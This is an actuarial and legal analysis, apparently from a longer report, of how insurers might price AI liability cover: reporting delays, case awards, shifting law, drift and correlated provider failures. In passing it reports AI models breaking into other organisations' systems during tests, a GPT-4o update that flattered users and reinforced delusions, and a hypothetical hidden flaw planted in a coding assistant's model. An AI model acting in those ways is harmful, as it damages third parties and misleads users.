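Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between a self-driving incident and its appearance in reports. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, 20 of which have a claim during the year, and that claims reach it just as slowly, with exponentially distributed delays. By 31 December it would know of about 59% of the claims, or 12 of the 20. If it then calibrated a 99% upper bound for annual losses on all 1,000 policies, it would use the 991st smallest loss. Because 988 policies would appear to have no losses, that is the third smallest of the 12 known claims. Only about a quarter of the 20 claims would fall within the bound, instead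 of about half, so losses above it would be roughly one and a half times as common as the insurer intended.

Legal claims can take much longer than 170 days. One entry from the May to July 2026 batch concerns a patient who had a stroke during sinus surgery in May 2023, allegedly because of an AI navigation system, and another a wrongful arrest in June 2021. Late claims may also arrive together because, as RAND points out, one court ruling can make a common practice grounds for suing many companies at once.

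Insurers and epidemiologists have long corrected for such delays. If 59% of claims normally arrive by the end of the year, an insurer with 12 claims divides by 0.59 and expects 20. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) applies such methods to cyber incidents, using data owned by the risk modelling firm AIR Worldwide. The correction requires a stable pattern of delays, which a new type of lawsuit may not have. It also adjusts only the total. The insurer still doesn't know which eight of the 988 apparently claim-free policies will have a claim, so it can't compute their calibration errors. It could calibrate on older years, for which nearly all the claims have arrived, but those policies covered older AI systems.

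Insurers can avoid much of the delay by selling "claims-made" policies, which pay for claims that arrive during the policy year, usually including those over somewhat earlier events. The insurer then knows the number of claims soon after the year ends, though not their final cost. However, a claim may reflect how the deployer used AI several years before.

### Mandatory reporting and pooled data

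Few laws require companies to report AI incidents (Mengesha and colleagues surveyed them as of May 2026). The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents from providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and from providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. These reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California requires a handful of frontier developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and New York will do the same from 2027. Neither state's law requires public disclosure. More countries may follow. Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI misconduct, reports that Australia's prime minister has released recommendations that include mandatory reporting.

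Companies have a good reason to resist reporting their AI's failures, since the reports could become evidence in lawsuits against them. McGregor told the May workshop that safety data and product liability are hard to separate, which makes it politically difficult to collect records of accidents and malfunctions. In November 2026, White House officials recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure, according to Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*. If agencies did so, reported incidents could rise while claims fell, and an insurer that used reports to predict claims would have to work out the relationship between them again.

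Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared incident database modelled on CyberAcuView, which pools data from cyber insurers. They also propose mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and an anonymous reporting scheme like the one NASA runs for aviation. They cite as a precedent the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists studied pooled malpractice claims and developed safer practices that helped to reduce deaths. The project is a good argument for pooling but a weaker precedent for pricing, because it did not count the operations that produced no claims and so could not measure how often things went wrong.

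They also suggest, less prominently, that regulators and Lloyd's of London collect basic figures on AI cover from insurers, possibly including the number of policies in force, premiums and loss ratios. This would be more useful for pricing because, if claim counts were added, claim frequency could be calculated by dividing claims by the number of policies, a figure that is currently missing.

Munich Re, AXA XL, Coalition and a few specialist firms sell AI cover, so they must already have some of the necessary data, including how many policies they have sold and which ones have produced claims. Little of this is likely to reach the public through regulators for now. An outsider would normally look for the loss data behind a price in insurers' filings with state regulators, but RAND found no standalone AI policies in the part of the American market where insurers file their policies.

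If ten insurers like the one in the running example pooled their data, they would have about 200 claims a year. Using all of those claims for calibration would be enough for a finite 99.5% bound on claim size. The insurers would have to contribute data on every policy, including the 98% without claims, and agree on what counts as one claim. They would also need to record losses before applying deductibles, so that insurers with different deductibles counted the same small losses.

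## How liability law sets the size of AI claims

Even complete claims records from ten insurers would show only what claims cost under the law at the time. A chatbot's wrong answer can cost the deployer's insurer nothing, only legal fees, or millions of dollars, depending on whom the law holds responsible and which losses it compensates. Courts have settled few of these questions for AI. Among the best-known cases, awards and settlements range from about C$800 to $1.5 billion, and the large ones were against companies that build AI rather than businesses that use it.

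### From a harm to a payment

A person who sues over an AI system needs a legal reason why the defendant should pay. In a negligence claim, the claimant argues that the defendant owed them a duty of care and didn't take reasonable care. In a product liability claim, they argue that the product was defective or lacked a proper warning. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product may have to pay no matter how careful it was. Defamation, copyright and consumer protection law each have their own tests.

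Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes a lawyer at the software company Ivanti who expects responsibility to depend on what the companies knew and which guardrails they had. The lawyer makes a negligence argument, comparing the companies to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. Under the common law, however, tiger owners are generally liable even if they locked the cage.

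The claimant also has to show that the defendant caused the harm, which is difficult when a model provider, a developer and a deployer all influenced what the system did. The court then puts a figure on the damage, which is harder for pain or lost reputation than for lost income or a cancelled contract, because there is no paperwork showing the amount. Some statutes set an amount per violation instead, and American juries can add punitive damages for bad conduct.

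Defence costs come on top, win or lose. If the claimant has a chance p of winning damages D, and the defence costs C, then fighting the claim costs the insurer on average

p × D + C

If an insurer has a 30% chance of losing $500,000 in court and a $50,000 legal bill, its expected cost is $200,000, which is also the average claim in the running example. The insurer would rather settle early for anything less. A settlement therefore depends on both sides' guesses about the law as well as the harm.

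### How contracts move the loss between AI firms

A contract between two companies doesn't normally take away an injured outsider's right to sue, but it can determine which company bears the cost. Suppliers of business software often cap their liability at roughly what the buyer paid over the past year. Suppose a deployer pays $60,000 a year for a model, and an error by the model costs one of the deployer's customers $500,000. The customer sues the deployer and wins. With such a cap, the deployer can recover only $60,000 from the model provider, even if the provider was entirely at fault.

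The deployer's insurer has the same problem, because an insurer that pays a claim takes over the policyholder's right to recover the money from others. Because of the cap, this claim costs the insurer $440,000, before any deductible, when it might otherwise have recovered everything it paid.

An indemnity, by contrast, is a promise to pay someone else's liability. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale discloses uncapped indemnities. Such promises reduce the losses of the businesses that hold them and increase the provider's.

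Other terms exclude some things from the provider's responsibility entirely. In its terms for schools, Anthropic disclaims responsibility for third-party features that a school chooses to use. A developer may also go bankrupt. The deployer then has to pay the developer's share too if the law makes each defendant liable for the full damages.

Two deployers with the same chatbot can thus have very different claim costs because their contracts differ. A severity model that leaves out the contract terms will give both the same interval, which will probably be too wide for one and too narrow for the other.

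### What the best-known cases have cost

| Case | Defendant's role | Legal theory | Amount | Status | Would a deployer's liability policy cover this kind of loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Deployer | Negligent misrepresentation | C$812 | Awarded in 2024 | Yes, but below most deductibles |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Developer and deployer | Defamation | $110 million to $210 million | Demanded | Often, if the policy includes defamation |
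| Raine v. OpenAI and similar suits | Developer | Wrongful death | Unspecified | Pending | Only if the policy includes bodily injury |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Developer | Consumer protection | Up to $50,000 per violation | Demanded | Rarely, because policies usually exclude fines |
| Autopilot crash, Florida | Manufacturer | Product liability | $243 million | Awarded by a jury in 2025 | No, this is the maker's risk |
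| Bartz v. Anthropic | Model provider | Copyright | $1.5 billion | Settled, with appeals filed | No, this concerns how a developer obtained training data |

The Air Canada case is the only one in the table against an ordinary deployer. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after the flight, which the airline's policy didn't allow. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of about C$812. Air Canada may well have spent more than that responding to the claim. If the chatbot had misled 1,000 passengers in the same way, the total would have been about C$812,000. The insurer's share would have depended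 on whether the policy treated them as one claim with one deductible, or as 1,000 claims with a deductible each.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, about legal action by the state's attorney general. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading Google's claims about the company. Wolf River says it lost $25 million of sales in 2024, and it is asking for at least $110 million. techhelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* gives the upper end of the demand as $210 million and notes that the allegations remain unproven. The demand is at least 700 times the value of that one contract, so an actuary who recorded the demand as the cost of the claim could overstate the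 cost by a factor of hundreds.

The claimant's public profile also matters, because an American public figure has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Wolf River is probably obscure enough to have to prove only negligence, according to Futurism's *Pants on Fire*, and its lost contracts are the kind of evidence that most defamation claimants lack. James Keene, a former FBI operative whom AI Overviews allegedly described as a convicted murderer, is suing for defamation "per se", for which the law presumes damage to reputation. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a judge let part of the case proceed in September. In July, Google also failed to get a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*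 (2026). Each ruling makes the case more expensive to defend and probably to settle, though neither awards any money.

A court in Munich went further in May 2026 and held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews. It issued an injunction with fines of up to €250,000 per breach, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google said it would appeal, according to Foo's *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026).

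In the wrongful-death suits, families argue that a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide or to a killing. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16 in April 2025, accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026). Insurers don't yet have a verdict in these suits that they can use to estimate the cost of such a claim. The most similar large award is against Tesla, over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software. The jury held Tesla one third responsible, which made its share of the compensation about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Some American states don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so an insurer may owe only the smaller part of even a record award.

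The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 mainly allege that it made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida had brought a similar suit in June. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The states want fines of up to $50,000 per violation (Radar Digital, *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks*, 2026). The total therefore depends on what a court counts as a violation. A thousand violations would cost up to $50 million, and a hundred thousand up to $5 billion. A deployer that advertised its chatbot as safe could face a similar suit, though its insurer might pay only the defence costs.

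Anthropic downloaded pirated books and settled with authors and publishers who said this infringed their copyright. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) lists 482,460 works, at about $3,000 each. Statutory damages could have ranged from $200 to $150,000 per work, or from $96 million to $72 billion in total. The same downloads, causing the same harm, could therefore have cost 750 times as much at the top of the legal range as at the bottom.

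Anthropic still faces claims outside that settlement. Owners of 1,802 works opted out, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that 100 of those authors and publishers have filed their own suits. At the statutory maximum, damages for the 1,802 works would total $270 million. The settlement also doesn't release claims about what Anthropic's models produce. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't pay the whole $1.5 billion, so the settlement figure isn't the loss its insurers recorded.

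### Whether these amounts can identify a tail

Only three rows of the table contain sums that a court awarded or a company agreed to pay. The sums for Air Canada and Tesla average about $121 million, and adding Anthropic's raises the average to $581 million.

The tail index is no more stable. A standard way to estimate it is the Hill estimator, which compares the k largest losses with the next one down:

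a = k / (sum of ln(each of the k largest losses / the next largest loss))

With k = 1, the estimator compares Anthropic's $1.5 billion with Tesla's $243 million and gives an index of 0.55, which implies an infinite mean. With k = 2, it compares both with Air Canada's few hundred dollars, and the index falls to 0.07. An actuary might reasonably add the $942 million that states won from Meta, since *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states are using the same approach against OpenAI. With k = 1, the index then rises to 2.15, which implies a finite mean and variance, so whether the estimated mean is finite depends on one debatable comparison.

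The size of a loss also depends on what the actuary counts as one loss. The Anthropic settlement is a single loss of $1.5 billion if counted by lawsuit, or 482,460 losses of about $3,000 each, with almost no tail, if counted by book. Insurance policies usually settle the count with a clause that combines related claims into one, and Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers specify in AI policies what makes claims related. Two insurers with different clauses could record different severities and tails for the same events.

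Conformal prediction avoids estimating the tail, but with only three cases it gives a weak bound. The largest of the three amounts, $1.5 billion, is a valid upper bound on the next claim at 75% coverage, and no finite bound is possible at higher coverage. Even the 75% bound requires the next claim to be exchangeable with these three, which is a strong assumption when they involve matters as different as a misquoted air fare, a car crash and a library of pirated books.

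The policy limit makes the problem less serious for an insurer of deployers. Suppose the insurer in the running example has collected 200 claims over ten years, averaging $200,000, and one policyholder agrees to a $1.5 billion settlement. Without a limit, that claim would raise the average to about $7.7 million. With the $1 million limit, the average would rise to about $204,000. A model provider needs much higher limits, and the price of its cover depends largely on the part of the tail that nobody can estimate.

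### How the law can change before a claim is paid

Liability claims take years to resolve, and the law can change in the meantime. New statutes usually apply only to later conduct, but a court's interpretation of existing law generally applies to pending cases. An insurer may therefore have to pay under a rule that no one had stated when it sold the policy.

The claim in the earlier example has a $50,000 legal bill and a 30% chance of losing $500,000, so its expected cost is $200,000. If a higher court rules that deployers are responsible for what their chatbots tell customers, the chance of losing might rise to 60%. The expected cost would then rise to $350,000, and the running example's pure premium would go from $4,000 to $7,000, even if no additional customers sue. If claim sizes follow an exponential distribution and all grow in the same proportion, a 90% upper bound based on the old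 claims would contain only 73% of the new ones.

Recent social media cases involved a similar change. Section 230, an American law, shields websites from liability for what their users post. In 2026, juries in California and New Mexico awarded more than $381 million against Meta and Google after claimants based their cases on the platforms' design instead of users' posts, according to *Jury Verdicts Against Meta, Google Tee up Fight Over Tech Liability Shield* (Jones, 2026). An insurer that had assumed Section 230 would defeat these suits would have set aside too little money for them.

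The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until then to write it into national law. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, and a court can presume that a product was defective if the company withholds evidence, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. The directive also removes the option countries had under the old one to cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical defective items, at no less than €70 million.

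The directive will affect most deployers less than developers. It makes manufacturers liable, including component suppliers, and applies to deployers mainly when they substantially modify the product. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would cover neither Moffatt's air fare nor a hiring tool's bias. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims still depend on 27 sets of national law.

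American states are making their own changes. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Another California law, SB 243, lets people sue companion chatbot operators that break its safety rules and recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A national insurer that pools its claims across states would mix cases in which the autonomy defence was available with cases in which it wasn't.

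In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. The legal experts Eastland consulted doubted that existing law was strong enough, and there are few precedents on whether the developer or the deployer should pay. In November, the White House instead recommended easing liability in return for disclosure. An actuary pricing a policy for 2027 has no good reason to assume that either position will last.

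An insurer can adjust past claims to reflect its best guess of next year's law, as it does for inflation. Inflation has a published index, but the insurer has to rely on legal opinion to estimate the effect of a court ruling that hasn't happened yet.

### Whether stricter liability makes AI easier to insure

Trout and colleagues want governments to reduce legal uncertainty and clarify liability, partly so that insurers can learn from incidents. The running example shows why clarity might matter more to an insurer than leniency. If a deployer's chance of losing in court is equally likely to be 30% or 60%, the expected pure premium is $5,500, but the true figure is either $4,000 or $7,000. Selling more policies doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the same chance applies to all of them. If a legislature settles on the stricter rule, the pure premium is $7,000. Deployers then pay more to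 cover expected claims, but the insurer no longer needs a loading for uncertainty about the rule.

*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report on American law, argues for strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and lighter rules for technologies that prove safer, perhaps including self-driving cars. Strict liability would remove the argument over whether a company was careful enough, which should reduce defence costs, though the parties could still dispute what caused the harm. Compulsory cover would reduce adverse selection, since careful firms would have to buy it too, and would give insurers a defined group of policyholders from which to calculate claim frequency.

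The report's proposal to expand punitive damages is harder to reconcile with predictable pricing. It is meant to address catastrophic risks that insurance can't cover, but it would also tie awards less closely to claimants' losses. The punitive damages against Tesla were already more than four times its share of the compensation.

Opponents of stricter liability point to the mid-1980s, when American insurers raised liability premiums steeply and stopped covering some activities. George Priest, a law professor at Yale, argued in 1987 that courts had caused the crisis by expanding what companies had to pay for. In his account, higher expected awards worsened adverse selection: the safest firms dropped their insurance and bore their own losses, which raised premiums for the rest and led more firms to leave. Other scholars put more of the blame on falling interest rates and a shortage of insurers'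 capital, which would make the episode weaker evidence against stricter liability for AI.

Cover for the largest developers is scarce under today's law. EconoFact cites a 2025 report that OpenAI couldn't buy as much cover as its lawsuits might require. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Clearer rules on fault wouldn't fix this, because the problem is how large the loss could be. If stricter rules made developers more likely to bear such a loss, insurers would probably offer even less cover.

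International nuclear treaties deal with both problems by making the plant's operator strictly liable and allowing countries to cap the amount. Insurers then know who will pay and can limit their cover to match the cap. But victims of a very large accident may go partly uncompensated unless the government steps in. The EU's revised directive imposes strict liability without a cap, so a developer that buys €100 million of cover will have to pay the rest of any larger judgment itself.

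## Whether past AI losses are exchangeable with future ones

An insurer's past and future AI policies probably aren't exchangeable. The law changes, and AI systems, their uses and the companies that buy cover often change faster, so old claims may not resemble new ones. Statisticians have developed versions of the conformal guarantee that don't require exchangeability, but each requires another condition that an AI insurer would struggle to meet.

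### Incidents and usage from 2023 to 2025

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, has tried to measure how often AI goes wrong per unit of use, much as road safety agencies count deaths per mile driven. Trout and colleagues describe the result, a comparison of two indices, in an appendix. Each index is an average of several public series scaled to equal 1 in 2023.

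The incident index has four series:

- generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's content moderation figures, including its reports of child abuse material
- the accounts Anthropic banned, and its own reports of such material
- American and other lawsuits over generative AI, of which AIUC counted 173 in the three years

The usage index combines the number of Google Gemini users, the number of ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the number of tokens (chunks of text) that models process, and business spending on access to models. AIUC counted business spending twice to balance the other four series, which mostly reflect consumer use.

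From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by a factor of 3.77 and the usage index by a factor of 19.26, so incidents per unit of usage fell to about 20% of their 2023 level.

AIUC then removed one series at a time, and the 2025 ratio stayed between 11% and 31%. When it removed two at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception kept only the two AI companies' own disclosures, which have hardly any data for 2023.

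The published ranges don't quite fit the method. Removing one of four positive numbers can raise their average by at most a third, so the incident index could rise from 3.77 to no more than 5.03. But AIUC reports 5.94 when it leaves out the AI Incident Database. This difference, which may come from how AIUC treated the missing 2023 figures, is a reason not to rely on the exact values.

AIUC admits that it has only three annual data points and that its incident index mixes actual harm, misuse that companies blocked, and unproven allegations in lawsuits. A company that gets better at detecting misuse will report more of it. Journalists may also lose interest in AI failures as they become routine, which would make the technology look safer than it is. AIUC suspects that this growing underreporting is the main bias in the database figures.

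The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures rose by a factor of 5.1 and ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about an eighth. AIUC also has a commercial interest in showing that AI is becoming easier to insure, although it claims only that usage grew substantially faster than incidents.

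The true incident rate per unit of usage could have stayed constant only if the share of incidents that are recorded fell by about 80%. That seems unlikely, but if it happened, old data measured per unit of usage could still be a fair guide to the future.

### The exposure unit decides the direction of the error

Suppose the insurer in the running example priced its 2025 policies using a claim frequency it estimated in 2023. Suppose also that its 1,000 deployers increased their usage in line with the index, their claims rose in line with incidents, and the average claim still cost $200,000.

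| Exposure unit | Pure premium based on 2023 data | True pure premium in 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-year | $4,000 | $15,080 | 73% too low |
| Unit of usage | $77,040 | $15,080 | 5.1 times too high |

The insurer has the same claims in both rows. If it counts policies, it misses the growth in activity and loses about $11,000 on each policy. If it counts usage, it assumes each conversation is as risky as in 2023, so competitors can easily undercut its price.

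Even the direction of the first error depends on how much of the growth came from existing deployers using AI more and how much from new ones, because the index measures only total usage. If the number of deployers had also risen 3.77 times, claims per policy would have stayed the same. With a larger rise, the old data would overstate the cost of a policy as well.

A compromise premium, proportional to usage to the power of 0.45 (roughly its square root), would have matched both indices. But that exponent comes from only two points, and it does not separate AI getting safer over time from heavy users being safer than light ones. A deployer that doubles its usage tomorrow, with the same model and safeguards, may well have twice as many claims.

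Usage can also jump during a policy period. According to Trout and colleagues, data from AIUC's partners suggest that this typically happens when a company moves an AI system from a pilot into production.

### Updates, new uses and safeguards

A model provider can suddenly change the risk on thousands of policies. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, and withdrew the update about a week later after users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. A deployer whose product ran on that model could have become riskier without changing anything itself. Providers also retire models, which forces their customers to move to ones with different faults.

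New capabilities create kinds of losses that don't appear in earlier claims. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents at the end of a one-year policy can handle tasks eight times as long as at the start. An insurer whose calibration set consists of disputes over chatbot refunds has no data on errors by agents that move money or delete databases.

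Safeguards can reduce the risk just as quickly. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from models of similar ability and age, the results varied widely between companies, apparently because their safeguards differed. A deployer's risk can therefore change when it switches provider or adds a filter, even if its industry, revenue and number of employees stay the same.

These changes may move claim frequency and severity in opposite directions. Trout and colleagues think that incidents per unit of usage are falling while the worst incidents are becoming more costly. If frequency fell by 80% and the average claim became five times as expensive, the pure premium per unit of usage wouldn't change, but an upper bound on claim size based on the old claims would be far too low.

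Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of building a system, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with ten years for cars. Five years of claims would therefore cover more than seven cycles for AI agents but only half a cycle for cars.

### When the riskiest firms buy

The group of policyholders can change even if the technology doesn't. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 deployers in the running example are careful, with a 1% chance of a claim in a year, and 200 are careless, with a 6% chance. The average is 2%, so the pure premium is $4,000. The careful firms have expected losses of only $2,000 each, and half of them decide the policy isn't worth the price.

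The remaining 600 policies have an average claim probability of about 2.7%, and the insurer needs a pure premium of $5,333. If it raises the price, more of the careful firms leave. Once only careless firms remain, the pure premium is $12,000. The insurer's first-year records were accurate for the firms it covered that year, but those firms aren't exchangeable with the ones that renew.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows how large these cross-subsidies might be. It uses a simulated portfolio to compare one flat price per AI product with prices based on the customer, the task and a log of the agent's actions. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 for each monitored task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. These dollar figures mean little outside the simulation, because the researchers generated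 the losses with rules that used the same information as the detailed prices. Still, the same model can be harmless in a test environment and very expensive in a regulated financial workflow.

Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers should cover agents with a defined role, fixed permissions and a history of comparable tasks, rather than general-purpose agents. This restriction would remove some causes of drift, since a refund agent that can't make payments this year won't start making them next year, but the provider could still update the underlying model. Their theorem on how much data such pricing requires assumes that all the tasks are independent draws from one distribution, so it can't show that last year's tasks resemble next year's.

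### How one failure reaches many policies

Three model providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A fault at one of them could produce claims on many policies at once, which insurers call accumulation risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and identified this dependence on a few providers as the clearest new problem for insurability. It cites Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who said that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but can't readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

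According to Hinton, RAND's report on AI insurance lists five ways in which AI losses accumulate, including dependence on a common model or cloud provider and universal attacks, which exploit the same weakness in many AI systems at once. Another is a legal shock, such as a court ruling that exposes many companies simultaneously. AI can also make ordinary cyberattacks more effective, through better phishing messages or faster discovery of software flaws, so losses may rise on policies held by companies that don't use AI.

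Trout and colleagues describe other sources of risk. Three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. Popular tools can have flaws, and researchers found one flaw that could have exposed customer data at companies using Salesforce's AI agents. Agents from different companies may also set off feedback loops, as trading algorithms have in financial markets.

They also give reasons for optimism. Providers offer several model families with different weaknesses, most application developers keep a backup from another provider, and companies patch flaws quickly. Attacks that would affect nearly all AI agents have so far appeared only as demonstrations.

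Backups help most when a model stops working. But a faulty model may keep giving plausible wrong answers, and a deployer that hasn't noticed the problem has no reason to switch. A backup would then prevent few of the resulting liability claims.

### The variance that pooling can't remove

Xu and colleagues use a simple model to show how a shared failure affects a portfolio. In a normal year, policies have independent losses with a mean of μ₀. With probability q, a shared failure occurs and the mean rises to μ₁. Let M be the average loss per policy across N policies.

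The variance of M has two parts. Within either kind of year the policies are independent, so the variance of their average is the variance of a single policy divided by N. The expected value of M also moves between years, equalling μ₀ with probability 1 − q and μ₁ with probability q. The variance of a quantity that takes just these two values is q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)². Adding the parts gives

Var(M) = V / N + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

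where V is the average of the single-policy variances in the two kinds of year. As N grows, the first term disappears and the second doesn't change.

Suppose that in one year out of fifty, a shared failure causes claims on 30% of the running example's policies instead of the usual 2%. The mean loss per policy is $60,000 in a year with a shared failure and $4,000 in a normal year. The following figures assume that the standard deviation of claim sizes equals their mean.

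| Number of policies | Standard deviation per policy, no shared failure | Standard deviation per policy, with shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4,000 | $9,010 |
| 1,000 | $1,260 | $7,970 |
| 10,000 | $400 | $7,850 |
| 100,000 | $130 | $7,840 |

The possibility of a shared failure raises the pure premium by only 28%, from $4,000 to $5,120, but with 1,000 policies it makes the standard deviation of total losses more than six times as large. An insurer that sets its total charge for risk at half that standard deviation would add about $4,000 per policy instead of $630.

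Spreading policies across providers reduces the insurer's risk more than selling more policies does. If the insurer divided its portfolio equally between three providers whose failures were independent, the minimum standard deviation would fall from $7,840 to about $4,530. Reducing it much further would require more providers, but three providers have most of the market.

The hardest number to estimate is q, the annual probability of a shared failure. The pure premium would be $4,280 if q were one in 200 and $6,800 if it were one in 20. The chance of going ten years without a shared failure would be 95% in the first case and 60% in the second, so a clean ten-year record could hardly distinguish them.

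Gen Re's *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* makes the same argument with an invented portfolio of 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $2 million limit. The insurer expects $50 million of ordinary losses a year. If 4,000 of its policyholders use the same AI coding assistant and someone plants a hidden flaw in the underlying model, the insurer could owe up to $8 billion. Gen Re argues that the insurer can calculate this maximum from its contracts but has no record to use in estimating the probability of such a loss.

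### Many policies but few years

Policies within one year can be exchangeable even when a shared failure links them. If the same update affects all of the insurer's 2026 policies in the same way, swapping any two of them leaves the joint distribution of losses unchanged. But a 2027 policy can't be swapped in, because the 2026 policies were all exposed to the same events and the 2027 policy will be exposed to different ones.

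A rare failure that affects many policies at once hardly changes the average coverage rate. Suppose an insurer with 1,000 policies uses normal years to calibrate a 99% upper bound on each policy's annual loss. Since 2% of policies have a claim in a normal year, the bound is the median claim. In a year with a shared failure, 30% of policies have a claim and half of those claims exceed the bound, so coverage falls to 85%. If such a year occurs about once in 50, average coverage is still 98.7%. But in that year the insurer has to pay 300 claims, and about 150 of them exceed the bound, compared with about ten in a normal year.

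For this kind of risk, the useful sample size is closer to the number of years than to the number of policies. An insurer with 5,000 policy-years of data collected over five years has a 90% chance of having seen no shared failure. Selling five times as many policies in those years wouldn't change that probability.

Conformal methods for grouped data account for this by treating each year as a group. With K past years, the insurer gives each year a weight of 1/(K + 1) and divides it equally among that year's policies. It assigns the remaining 1/(K + 1) to an infinitely large error, because the coming year could be worse than all the others. The 90% bound is the smallest value with at least 90% of the total weight at or below it.

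This method assumes that years are exchangeable with one another and that policies within the same year are also exchangeable. The usual minimum sample sizes then apply to the number of years, so a finite 90% bound requires at least nine years of data and a finite 99% bound requires at least 99, however many policies each year contains.

Smaller groups would accumulate faster. An insurer could collect 99 months of data in just over eight years, but months aren't exchangeable because neighbouring months resemble each other more than distant ones do. The insurer could instead group policies by model release, since many shared failures originate there, but providers design each release to differ from the last.

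### How much coverage the drift can cost

Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani take a different approach in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*. They allow the data to drift and prove a limit on how much coverage is lost. The insurer gives each past case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, usually with more weight on recent cases, and uses the weighted errors to set its interval. The coverage rate then falls short of its target by at most

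(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole data set changes when past case i and the new case swap places. The measure is total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and nothing is lost, whatever the weights. If the cases are independent, the paper shows that

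dᵢ ≤ 2δᵢ − δᵢ²

where δᵢ is the distance between the distribution of past case i and that of the new case.

Suppose the claim probability rises from 2% to 8%, about as much as AIUC's incident index would imply for an unchanged group of deployers. Suppose also that the deployers look identical to the insurer, their losses are independent and claim sizes don't change. The loss distributions before and after the rise differ by six percentage points, so δ is 0.06 and dᵢ is at most 0.1164. With 500 calibration policies of equal weight, the coverage rate can fall by at most 11.6 percentage points. A 99% upper bound on annual losses is therefore guaranteed to hold for at least 87.4% of policies.

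In this simple case, the insurer can also calculate dᵢ exactly. Before the swap, the chance that the past policy has a claim and the new one doesn't is 0.02 × 0.92, or 1.84%. After the swap, it is 0.08 × 0.98, or 7.84%. The difference is again six points, so dᵢ is 0.06 and the guaranteed rate rises to about 93%. The actual rate is 96%, because 8% of new policies have claims and half of those claims exceed the bound, which is the median claim.

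The pure premium has risen from $4,000 to $16,000, while coverage has fallen only from 99% to 96%. Even a 90% interval that contained only zero would still contain the actual loss for 92% of policies, so an insurer that monitored only its coverage rate would not notice that its claims costs had quadrupled.

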